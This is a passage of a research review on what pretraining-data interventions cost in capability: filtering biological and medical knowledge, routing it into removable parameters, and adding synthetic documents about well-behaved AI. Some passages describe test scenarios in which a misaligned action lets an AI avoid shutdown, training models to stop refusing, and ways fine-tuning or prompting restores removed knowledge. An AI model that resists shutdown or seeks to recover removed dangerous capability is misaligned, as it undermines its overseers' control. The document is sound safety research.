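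These models were also fairly weak. The team stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. It scored 53%, while the similar-sized Llama 3.1 8B scored 72%. These results would not reveal a loss that appears only in more capable models. The claim that filtering did no harm also excludes biology, so it doesn't show whether filtering hurt performance on harmless biology, where the harm should be greatest.

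Chen and colleagues did test a neighbouring subject. Their measure was a relative score, which for multiple-choice tests is

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{\text{filtered}} - a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{unfiltered}} - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

where a is accuracy. A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the model was reduced to guessing. For code and prose they used a similar ratio of perplexities.

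At the chosen threshold, accuracy on the harmful questions fell 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. The model knew little about the subject to begin with, so this drop cut its margin over guessing by 33%, from 8.7 points to 5.8. If the stated uncertainties are standard errors, the relative drop in that margin could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%.

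The harmless subjects were prose, code, mathematics, general MMLU questions, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any of them at that threshold. Across the other thresholds, mathematics scores rose at some and fell at others, which looks like noise. Chemistry and biology scores fell most when the filter was too aggressive. The experiment supports the claim that filtering can remove some harmful knowledge with little loss elsewhere, but two-thirds of the model's margin over guessing on the harmful questions survived. It doesn't establish how much near-complete removal would lower chemistry and biology scores.

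Both teams also got some guidance from their tests about what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from papers in a collection that includes the papers experts used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. A developer worried about real hazards would have less precise guidance and might have to remove more text for the same effect.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering, despite the capability loss, gives a kind of protection that later training does not. When they fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, the filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered one. They also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Its effect disappeared quickly under further training, even when that training used only harmless encyclopedia text.

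Filtered models could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt, which weakens the defence for open models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running its own model could recover some of the lost capability by giving trusted users access to a database of the removed material. A biologist with that access would lose less from the filter than the benchmark scores suggest.

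They also tried to make the filtered models even more ignorant by adding false documents about biological threats to the midtraining data. This failed, and in several tests the models' scores on the removed subject went up.

### The price of sorting the corpus

O'Brien and colleagues counted about 2.6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for filtering with both the word list and the classifier throughout, or 0.83% of the 3.1 × 10²² used in one training run. Using the classifier only in midtraining lowered this to 0.61%. About 70% of the larger total went to preparation, mostly to have language models write and label examples for the classifier. Running the classifier took only about 0.25% of the training compute, because the word list had already cleared more than 90% of the documents on ordinary processors. Running the classifier on every document would have taken close to 3%.

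Filtering looks more demanding when measured by chip time than by operation count. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, while a training run took about 15,600. Filtering therefore used 18% as much chip time as training, compared with 0.83% by operation count. The chips probably spent much of the time waiting for text or for the word search, so a better-organised pipeline could narrow the gap. A team can also reuse a filtered corpus for many models, which spreads the chip time across them.

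The labelled examples may be the bigger obstacle. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. The compute contract for all of the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining runs was $476,000. A team that wants to filter a subject without such a dataset would have to pay experts to make one, or rely on a language model's judgement about what is dangerous.

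### What developers disclose

AI companies have said for some time that they filter dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes using classifiers to remove several kinds of harmful content, including CBRN information. OpenAI also said there that most of its effective safety work came after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two open-weight models, has a similar statement about CBRN data.

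Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give the most specific public figure in a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They say that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. They trained the larger gpt-oss model and o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose training data had not gone through the same cut, to stop refusing requests. The two models then did about equally well on general and biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

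So halving the biology data had no visible downside or benefit. The comparison is loose, because the two models may differ in much besides their biology data. The result is still plausible, because a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything they could find and saw a large effect on the removed knowledge.

Meta says in *Scaling how we build test advanced AI* that protections for its Muse Spark model begin with filtering the training data. It gives less detail than other developers, and says in the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that describing its full set of chemical and biological safeguards would weaken them. Meta rated the model as high risk in chemistry and biology before mitigations. If the version it rated had already been trained on filtered data, which seems likely, the filter left a good deal of capability in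 place.

Not every developer filters for this kind of knowledge yet. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam team filtered out duplicates, personal data and adult content, and planned to add detectors for individual harms later.

None of these statements gives a capability cost that could be compared with those in the two experiments. O'Brien and colleagues looked at public mentions of filtering by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2025 and found no precise account of what the companies removed, how much, by what method, or how they judged the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that model cards still often omit the amount of data filtered and the compute spent on filtering, which makes precise comparisons difficult. Chen and colleagues disclose more than most about Anthropic's own experiment, but not the share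 of documents removed or the compute their classifier used.

In its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind much of the paper's work, attributes developers' silence to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. A researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) gave the same reasons. EleutherAI took its results as a sign that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much, because removing about a tenth of a model's training data had little effect on most benchmarks. That interpretation is reasonable for one 6.9-billion-parameter model and one subject, but only the companies that train the largest models have the numbers to check it at that scale.

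## How filtering changes as models grow

A larger model may learn more from the harmful text that a filter misses, but it can also learn harmless subjects better from the remaining text. To measure the net effect, Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with more training data for larger models.

Their forget domain was medicine, and the nearest retain domain was biology. They counted clinical information, human physiology, virology and immunology as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry or non-medical genetics. The boundary with biology is therefore narrow, as it would be for a filter aimed at dangerous pathogens. They trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In early tests, even the largest models trained on more general web text did too badly on medical exams to be useful for the experiment.

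### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Only about 23% of the documents in this corpus contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical. A document filter therefore discards roughly as much non-medical text as medical text, and it misses medical sentences in other documents.

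They tried two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context, but the training procedure doesn't teach it to predict them. In token removal, a placeholder also replaces each flagged token, so the model never sees it. Both fit one formula:

$$L(\theta) \propto -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_{t-1})$$

Here m_t is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. Under masking, the context x̃ is the original text. Under removal, it is the text with flagged tokens replaced by placeholders. Masking keeps the context readable, but a model can still learn something about medical words by using them to predict the harmless words that follow. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

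Token filtering needs a label for every token, and none existed. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They used a language model to pick out about 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one. Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken too much computation, so they labelled a sample and used it to train a small classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.89 on web text.

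By a rough estimate, running the classifier over the corpus would take less than a tenth of the compute used to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model. That share falls as models grow, if the same classifier is still good enough.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models at a range of filtering thresholds, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models had lower loss on biology than the document-filtered ones.

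### The slowdown on medicine

Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000× on medical text, compared with about 30× for document filtering. If compute grows with the square of model size, the token-filtered model was equivalent on medical text to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model to one with about 330 million.

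The filtered models also scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss on the subjects they meant to keep, except a slight one in biology. Among versions of the models trained to chat, the token-filtered ones answered people's common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the baseline. One attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Filtering barely reduced performance on ordinary instructions, though this result comes from a single run.

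Filtering has to start early to have this effect. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting to mask medical tokens 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the midtraining data, which is much less expensive, would therefore lose most of the benefit.

### Why the gap widens

The slowdown grows because the filtered models have a smaller scaling exponent on medicine, so their medical loss falls more slowly as compute increases. Suppose that the baseline's loss is k·C^(−α) and the filtered model's is k_f·C^(−α_f). Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

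$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b} = \left(\frac{k_f}{k}\right)^{1/\alpha} C_f^{\,1-\alpha_f/\alpha}$$

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the slowdown is the same at every size. If α_f is smaller than α, the slowdown grows as a power of compute. Hypothetically, if α were 0.1 and α_f were 0.05, the slowdown would grow with the square root of compute, so 100 times as much compute would make it ten times as large.

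The filtered model still improves at medicine as it grows. In the same example, 100 times as much compute brings it level with a baseline that has ten times as much compute as the one it matched before. A 7,000× slowdown puts it far behind an unfiltered model of the same size, but a much larger filtered model could still know more medicine than a small unfiltered one.

Roland and colleagues found the same pattern with other subjects, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They speculate that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning how language works in general, which it can do without the removed text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its progress comes from learning facts specific to the subject. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

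### The loss on subjects that should stay

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured the effect of filtering on the retain side. They trained models of four sizes with document and token filters, again using medicine as the forget domain and biology as the retain domain. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss compared with an unfiltered model. The general text is made up of documents that their document filter would have kept. For the questions, they measured the loss on the text of the correct answer.

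| Parameters | Filter | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | −0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 113 million | Token | +0.02 | +0.80 | +2.39 |
| 224 million | Document | −0.02 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| 224 million | Token | +0.03 | +0.61 | +2.47 |
| 521 million | Document | −0.02 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| 521 million | Token | +0.03 | +0.72 | +2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | Document | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
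| 1.03 billion | Token | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |

The document filter slightly lowered the loss on general text. Glarou and Jaggi trained every model for the same number of steps, so the models with document filtering trained on more general text than the baseline.

The token filter made general text slightly harder to predict. A rise of 0.03 in loss would be equivalent to losing about 11% of the training compute if the baseline's loss were 2.5 and α were 0.1. Some of the rise is probably intended, because documents that pass a document filter still contain medical sentences. The larger rise at 1.03 billion parameters can't be attributed to model size, because Glarou and Jaggi also raised the share of tokens filtered from 15% to 20% for that model.

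The damage to biology didn't shrink as the models grew. For both filters and at every size, the loss on medical questions rose 2.8 to 4.1 times as much as the loss on biology questions, so the token filter did more damage to both subjects in about the same proportion. These figures don't refute Rathi and Radford's threshold sweep, because a document filter would have to remove more text to match the token filter on medicine, and its damage to biology might then rise faster. But they don't clearly show an advantage for token filtering.

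### Labelling errors

Rathi and Radford tested how much labeling errors matter by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. The classifier already disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Raising the error rate a little above that made filtering much less effective, but further increases did less additional damage.

Random errors may not represent real ones well. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole type of document, such as forum posts or text in another language, and a model could learn a good deal from a coherent body of text like that.

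Rathi and Radford's remedy is to lower the threshold, which trades precision for recall. Some harmless text survives even an aggressive filter, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from it. As models grew to 521 million parameters, the more aggressive filters got closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss elsewhere. But at any given size, they also made the models worse on every subject.

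Whether this trade is worthwhile therefore depends on having spare compute and enough harmless text left. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that larger models are less harmed by irrelevant text and do better with looser quality filters. But the ability to extract useful information from noisy text would also help a model learn from stray harmful passages.

Coarse labels harm filtering less than random labelling errors do. Classifiers trained on sentence or document labels produced only slightly worse filters than those trained on token labels, though the gap grew with model size. Rathi and Radford also trained a classifier on labels from a much weaker model. The new classifier was more accurate than the weaker model at labelling tokens but less accurate at labelling documents. This result matters for subjects that lack a reliable labeller.

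### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Developers can also cope with missing labels by keeping harmful text in the corpus but confining what the model learns from it to parameters they can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small share of the parameters in each layer for the knowledge to be removed. Training on text labelled as harmful updates only these parameters. The model trains on text confidently labelled as harmless with these parameters switched off, so it learns to work without them. Training on unlabelled text updates the whole network. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

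The test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain, and compared the method with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows the compute penalty, which is 100% minus equivalent compute.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
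|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Reserved parameters | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because they also saw extra general text. Reserving parameters removed the most biology knowledge, but it was the only method that made the model worse on general subjects, a loss equivalent to 5% of compute (the paper also gives 6%).

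As Shilov and colleagues point out, their method has the highest biology loss for any given loss on the retained subjects. But the weak filter came close on biology and reduced capability in related subjects far less. The extra removal is worthwhile only if the biology knowledge that the weak filter leaves behind is a serious danger.

The case for the method is stronger when many labels are missing. The team trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. After deletion, what remained of a 64-million-parameter model had learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. That is a leakage of about 0.7%, compared with 100% for a filter that missed the same tokens.

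Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging. But these models are tiny, and English and Spanish are much easier to separate than biology and medicine. The experiment measured the compute penalty at only one model size on Wikipedia, so it doesn't show whether the penalty shrinks or grows with scale.

Roland and colleagues took a similar approach at larger scale with GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always updates its module but updates the rest of the network only some of the time. Switching off a module removes most of what the model learned from that subject's text. One training run can replace the five that data filtering would need to produce a general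 model and four variants, each with one extra subject.

From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM performed similarly to data filtering on both the core data and the removed subjects. As the models grew, their performance on the core data changed little, but they fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects. Performance on retained virology at 5 billion parameters was better than the trend, but Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients at that size, so it isn't evidence of a benefit from scale.

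GRAM slightly reduced capability on core data, by an amount that depended on the details of training. In a test with 200-million-parameter models, its compute ratio on core data was 0.94 with one way of combining gradients and 0.99 with another. On the removed subjects, the ratio was about 0.7 with both methods. That is a slowdown of only about 1.4×, whereas Rathi and Radford report slowdowns in the thousands.

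This difference probably arises because Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source. They treated specialist papers as removable but left educational web pages in the core data, and those pages presumably included plenty about viruses and computer security. The gap widens with scale in both experiments, but its size differs between them.

They also trained 400-million-parameter models with half of the labels missing. Filtering treated the unlabelled half as ordinary text, so the model learned much of what the filter was meant to remove. The filtered model's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. On core data, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering, so GRAM's better removal came with a loss equivalent to about 3% of the compute.

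Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption, in which a module that has specialised in a subject through labelled text also picks up most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. Shilov and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in their models, where unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved parameters. Neither team tested half-labelled data in models with billions of parameters.

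### How far the trend extends

All of these experiments use common subjects as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Medical text made up a large part of Rathi and Radford's corpus, and biology was 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, while the material that O'Brien and colleagues targeted was probably about 1% of theirs. Filtering out a rarer subject removes less text, so it should reduce the model's other capabilities less. But the effect on the subject itself is harder to measure, because a small unfiltered model barely knows it.

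Filters also select text by subject, but the text that gives a model an ability isn't always about that subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential tokens could pass a classifier because they contain no obvious medical knowledge. A dangerous task may depend on general laboratory skill and reasoning, and filters are designed to keep the text that teaches these.

The models are also far smaller than commercial ones and were trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter. The 5-billion-parameter model trained on about 100 billion tokens, so an equally accurate filter would let through about 100 times as much harmful text in a run of 10 trillion. Rathi and Radford accept that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples the filter missed.

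Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Poisoning usually teaches a model a simple behaviour, so the comparison with learning a technical subject is loose, but the finding is still a reason not to extend the power law by several orders of magnitude. A larger model may also be more capable than the model that labels its training data. Rathi and Radford used labelling models much more capable than the ones they trained, but a frontier developer doesn't have that advantage.

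Later access to the removed text would reduce the benefit of filtering, and a small amount is sometimes enough when the model is fine-tuned on it. Among Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the document-filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of such papers, roughly the length of a novel. The token-filtered model needed 230,000 tokens.

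The unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, so part of this quick recovery is probably just learning the style of medical papers. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, recovering the lost biology took 85 to 92 million tokens, about two-thirds of the biology text in the original corpus. How long the protection lasts evidently depends on what the attacker has to recover.

At the largest size Rathi and Radford tested, undoing token removal took about nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering. Roland and colleagues also found that larger filtered models were harder to restore, but they used about half a million tokens at every size, which is a smaller share of the training data for larger models.

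Glarou and Jaggi tried to make filtering more durable by adding a step, once every 50 training steps, that raised the model's loss on the most medical documents. Recovery then took three times as many tokens as with filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as many at 1.03 billion. Loss on biology questions rose by 1.01 at the smaller size and 0.59 at the larger, although they used a gentler setting for the larger model.

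Information removed by filtering can be supplied in the prompt without any training, and models get better at learning from a prompt as they grow. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtered models could use removed facts supplied this way, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of theirs. A model with a search tool could find the missing text itself. The slowdowns in these experiments were measured in models without outside text, so they probably overstate how far behind a filtered model would be when it can look things up.

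Rathi and Radford think filtering would still help in that case. A model that has to work out an unfamiliar subject from search results must reason about it at length, and they argue that this gives a monitoring system more text to check for misuse. They didn't test this defence, which works only where a company runs the model and can read its reasoning.

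## What adding documents about well-behaved AI costs

Adding documents to a corpus removes nothing from it, so a model loses capability only if the new text, or the extra training on it, does some harm. The main public evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who added documents about well-behaved AI at three points in the training of their 6.9-billion-parameter models and compared the finished models on seven benchmarks. The models with added documents scored a few points lower on average, and Tice and colleagues concluded that there was no notable safety tax. The results on individual benchmarks are less reassuring, but they are so inconsistent that much of the loss may be due to chance.

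### How the documents went in

The documents were based on a test made up of 4,174 two-option scenarios, which Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write. In each scenario, the misaligned action offers the AI some advantage, such as avoiding a shutdown. Claude based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles, essays and podcast transcripts about AI risk, and the other 1,503 on a textbook.

For each scenario in the larger group, two inexpensive models (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) wrote documents about an AI in a similar situation that takes the aligned action. The documents resemble research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts or science fiction. The AI often considers the misaligned action before rejecting it. The same models wrote a comparison set in which the AI takes the misaligned action.

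In the first variant, Tice and colleagues mixed the documents in throughout pretraining and midtraining, at about 1% of the tokens in each. In the second, they added about 500 million tokens of documents to midtraining only. In the third, they trained the finished baseline on 1 billion more tokens, half of them documents and half text from midtraining.

Adding the documents throughout cut the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 9% on the scenarios drawn from articles.

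Writing both sets of documents, about a billion tokens in total, cost roughly $500, compared with about $35,000 in chip time for one full training run. At the same prices, a developer with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would pay about $50,000 to keep the documents' share at 1% without repeating any, which is negligible at that scale.

The kind of document mattered more. Tice and colleagues also trained models on about 880 million tokens of fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a kindly AI companion. The fiction improved the models' behaviour much less than the short documents did. They suspect this is because most of the words in a novel are about plot and scenery. The short documents also resembled the test, which gave them an advantage.

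### The capability scores

All the models went through the same post-training before the capability tests. Besides MMLU, PIQA and IFEval, the benchmarks were ARC-Easy (school science questions), GSM8K (school maths problems), PopQA (factual questions about people and things) and CUTE (spelling and other questions about the characters in words). For some models, Tice and colleagues had also removed discussion of AI from the corpus.

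The table gives the scores in percent. The last column is this report's own average of the seven rounded scores, so it may be off by a few tenths.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49.3 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 10 | 31 | 44.7 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 62 | 11 | 32 | 47.1 |
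| Aligned documents in a final stage | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 10 | 32 | 47.4 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 80 | 37 | 54 | 65 | 9 | 26 | 46.0 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 53 | 84 | 36 | 58 | 62 | 10 | 32 | 47.9 |
| Misaligned documents in a final stage | 52 | 85 | 38 | 63 | 62 | 10 | 32 | 48.9 |
| Filtered, no documents | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 61 | 10 | 28 | 47.9 |
| Filtered, aligned documents throughout | 53 | 84 | 24 | 66 | 59 | 11 | 30 | 46.7 |
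| Filtered, aligned documents in midtraining | 52 | 79 | 34 | 69 | 64 | 9 | 32 | 48.4 |
| Filtered, aligned documents in a final stage | 52 | 79 | 36 | 64 | 63 | 9 | 31 | 47.7 |

The baseline's published average score is 0.49, and the three unfiltered models trained with aligned documents average 0.45 to 0.47. Tice and colleagues describe the loss as 2 to 4 percentage points. Before rounding, the loss is about 4.6 points for the model trained on the documents throughout and about 2 points for the other two.

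Some single benchmarks fell by more than the average. With aligned documents throughout, ARC-Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points. The PIQA drop is worse than it looks because guessing scores 50% on its two-option questions, so the model's margin over guessing shrank from 16 points to 5. Both benchmarks have around 2,000 questions, so sampling error is only a point or two and can't explain these drops.

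Both models that got aligned documents late in training scored 47% on MMLU, down from the baseline's 53%. The drop is about a fifth of the baseline's margin over guessing. It is also nearly half the gap between Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023 that scored 45%, and OLMo 3 7B, from 2025, which scored 58%.

Tice and colleagues write that MMLU and IFEval scores were largely consistent. This is true of IFEval, and nine of the eleven models in the table scored between 51% and 53% on MMLU. The two exceptions on MMLU are the models trained in the way the paper presents as most practical, with documents added late to an unfiltered corpus.

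### Filtering out discussion of AI

Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged any document that named an AI company, used a term such as "large language models", or combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "dangerous". They designed the list to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as about misaligned AI or similar conflicts, while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which they replaced with random documents from the rest of the corpus.

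The list was crude. It caught, for example, a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a professional networking course. Tice and colleagues say that a filter like this is probably unsuitable for a production model.

Even so, the filtered model's average was only 1.4 points below the baseline. Half of that came from CUTE, which fell from 33% to 28%. This part of the loss is probably noise, since there's no obvious reason why training on less text about AI would make a model worse at spelling, and all three filtered models with added documents scored 30% or more on CUTE. None of the seven benchmarks tests knowledge about AI, which this filter should damage most.

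Adding aligned documents to the filtered corpus had little effect on the average benchmark score. Compared with the filtered model, the average fell by 1.1 points when the documents were included throughout training, rose by 0.6 when they were included only in midtraining, and barely changed when they were added in a final stage. But one score, GSM8K, fell sharply from 35% to 24% when the documents were included throughout.

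### Possible reasons for the loss

Tice and colleagues added the documents on top of the normal token budget, so the documents didn't displace other text. Even if they had displaced 1% of the training tokens, the loss would have risen by about 0.1% under the invented power law with α = 0.1, which is too little to matter.

Tice and colleagues suggest that almost any addition to the corpus might move a model away from the best mixture for MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, because the corpus's builders had optimised it partly for those tests. The losses do mostly fall on these four benchmarks, which account for 29 of the 32 points lost across all seven by the model with aligned documents throughout.

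But the other three benchmarks couldn't have shown much of a loss. The baseline scored only 11% on PopQA, and IFEval scores probably depend mostly on post-training, which was the same for every model. Filtering changed far more of the tuned corpus than adding documents did, and the four scores fell by only 3 points in total. This is limited evidence that adding documents does little harm, because the text that replaced the filtered documents came from the same tuned corpus, while synthetic documents are a different kind of text.

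If unfamiliar text causes the loss, misaligned documents should do about as much harm as aligned ones, and on PIQA they did. The models with aligned documents scored 55%, 58% and 63%, depending on when the documents were added, and the models with misaligned documents scored 54%, 58% and 63%. This suggests that the loss on PIQA did not depend on whether the AI in the documents behaved well.

MMLU scores don't fit this pattern. The score stayed at 52–53% when misaligned documents were added late, and when aligned documents were added late to the filtered corpus. Only adding aligned documents to the unfiltered corpus lowered it, to 47%, and nothing in the experimental design explains why. Chance doesn't explain it well either, because the same drop appeared in two models with separate midtraining and post-training.

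Another explanation from Tice and colleagues is that the models saw their data in a different order. This applies only to the models trained with the documents throughout, because the others started from the baseline's pretraining checkpoint. The final-stage model was identical to the baseline until the end of midtraining, so its 6-point drop on MMLU must have come from the last billion tokens or post-training.

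The cost of that last stage may have a separate cause. Midtraining had lowered the learning rate to zero, and the final stage raised it back to midtraining's starting level. A restart like this can disturb a finished model whatever text it trains on. Training on narrow new text can also make a model lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix in text the model has already seen. O'Brien, a co-author of the study and the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, says that safety researchers often skip this step. Tice and colleagues used it for half of the final stage.

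Repetition may have affected the models trained on documents throughout. Documents made up 1% of pretraining tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, but the aligned set held only about 500 million. Unless the set was expanded, the model saw each document about ten times in pretraining and again in midtraining. Repeated text teaches a model little after the first few times, but these tokens were added to the other training data rather than replacing it, so the repetition should mostly have wasted compute.

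Each condition was run only once, so variation between runs could account for much of the rest. The two models that had aligned documents throughout lost points on different benchmarks. The unfiltered one lost 11 points each on ARC-Easy and PIQA, while the filtered one lost 11 on GSM8K and nothing on ARC-Easy or PIQA. If the documents damaged a particular ability, the same scores should have fallen in both models. Drops of 11 points are larger than the 2–4% that Allen-Zhu attributes to randomness in smaller models, but a table with 77 scores is likely to contain a few outliers.

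The baseline may also have scored high by chance. It has the highest average of the eleven models, and six of the others are unfiltered models that differ from it only in their added documents. If the baseline scored a point or two above what its recipe usually produces, all six comparisons would show a loss that the added documents didn't cause, so they are much weaker evidence than six independent comparisons. The small changes on the filtered corpus, which has a different baseline, fit this explanation.

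Finally, Tice and colleagues tested every model with the same settings for the number of worked examples in each prompt and the randomness of the answers. They chose the settings that gave the best scores for the models as a group, so a model that would have done better with other settings looks less capable than it is.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Tice and colleagues publicly released their whole suite of models, so the easiest first step is to measure the models' loss on unseen text from several subjects, or test them on benchmarks that no one used to tune the corpus. If the models with added documents did worse on these tests too, overtuning couldn't be the main explanation, but it would look much more likely if their scores fell only on the four benchmarks used for tuning.

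Tice and colleagues didn't have a data-matched baseline for the final stage, so adding one would be the next step. Baines and colleagues made one for their own models, which had up to 110 billion parameters, by training it on the same number of tokens of unrelated ordinary text.

A fuller experiment could put copies of the baseline through three different final stages, all with the same learning rate and the same repeated text as half of the data. The other half would be the aligned documents for one group, ordinary web text for another, and, for the third, synthetic documents written by the same models on subjects unrelated to AI. If all three groups lost points, the likely cause would be the extra stage itself. If only the two groups with synthetic documents lost points, the likely cause would be the synthetic style. If only the group with aligned documents lost points, the cause would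 be the content of those documents.

Each group would need several runs with different seeds. If the difference in average score between a modified model and its paired control has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, three pairs could detect only losses of at least about 3.5 points, by the formula for the smallest significant difference. The late variants lost less than that. Five pairs could detect a loss of about 1.8 points.

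A final stage and its post-training take about 5 billion tokens, plus five hours of preference training on six chips. This is roughly 1% of the compute of a full training run. Fifteen final stages with post-training would take about a sixth of the compute that Tice and colleagues spent on a single model.

The same test for documents added throughout pretraining would be much more expensive, because every seed needs its own full run. Five pairs of runs would cost around $350,000 at their prices. The test would also settle the question of data order if the baselines' text were reshuffled in the same way.

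### Later work on larger models

Geodesic Research, the Cambridge organisation where Tice and colleagues did this work, has since moved away from full pretraining runs. It says that midtraining is sufficient and lets its researchers start from larger and more capable open models. Frontier laboratories had also told it that they could adopt a midtraining method more easily. The group is therefore less likely to repeat its original pretraining runs with more seeds.

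Its researchers now mostly use Nemotron 3 Super, an open Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active per token. In an online comment, O'Brien described experiments in which they gave the model general midtraining, then trained it on synthetic documents, and then fine-tuned it on conversations. He said the model acted on what it had learned from the documents and was as capable as a baseline trained without them, but he gave no figures.

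The group used the same model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). Young, a coauthor, says the documents describe AIs that are misaligned only in a special mode, marked by a newly invented token. These documents have a different purpose from those in the original study, so a capability comparison using them would not be a direct replication. A closer replication is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which tested the original kind of midtraining on a model similar to o4-mini.

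If O'Brien's result holds up, larger models may be able to train on documents about well-behaved AI without losing capability. But comparing the Nemotron experiments with the earlier ones can't show that model size made the difference, because they also differ in corpus, documents and training schedule, and the loss in the smaller models may have been partly noise.

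## What rewriting and annotating harmful text costs

Developers who rewrite or annotate harmful text try to keep its facts and change what the model learns to do with them. A filter that deletes a web page about a massacre removes the history along with the hateful commentary. A rewritten page can describe the same event and explain why it was wrong, and an annotated page keeps every original word. Neither method removes a subject from the training data, so both should damage the model's capability less than deletion does. Most of the extra work is in preparing the data, because a model has to read the text and often write new words.

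Rewriting and annotating harmful text are meant to shape a model's disposition. They don't replace the filters that O'Brien and colleagues used against biological threats, because annotating a weapon recipe leaves the recipe in the training data.

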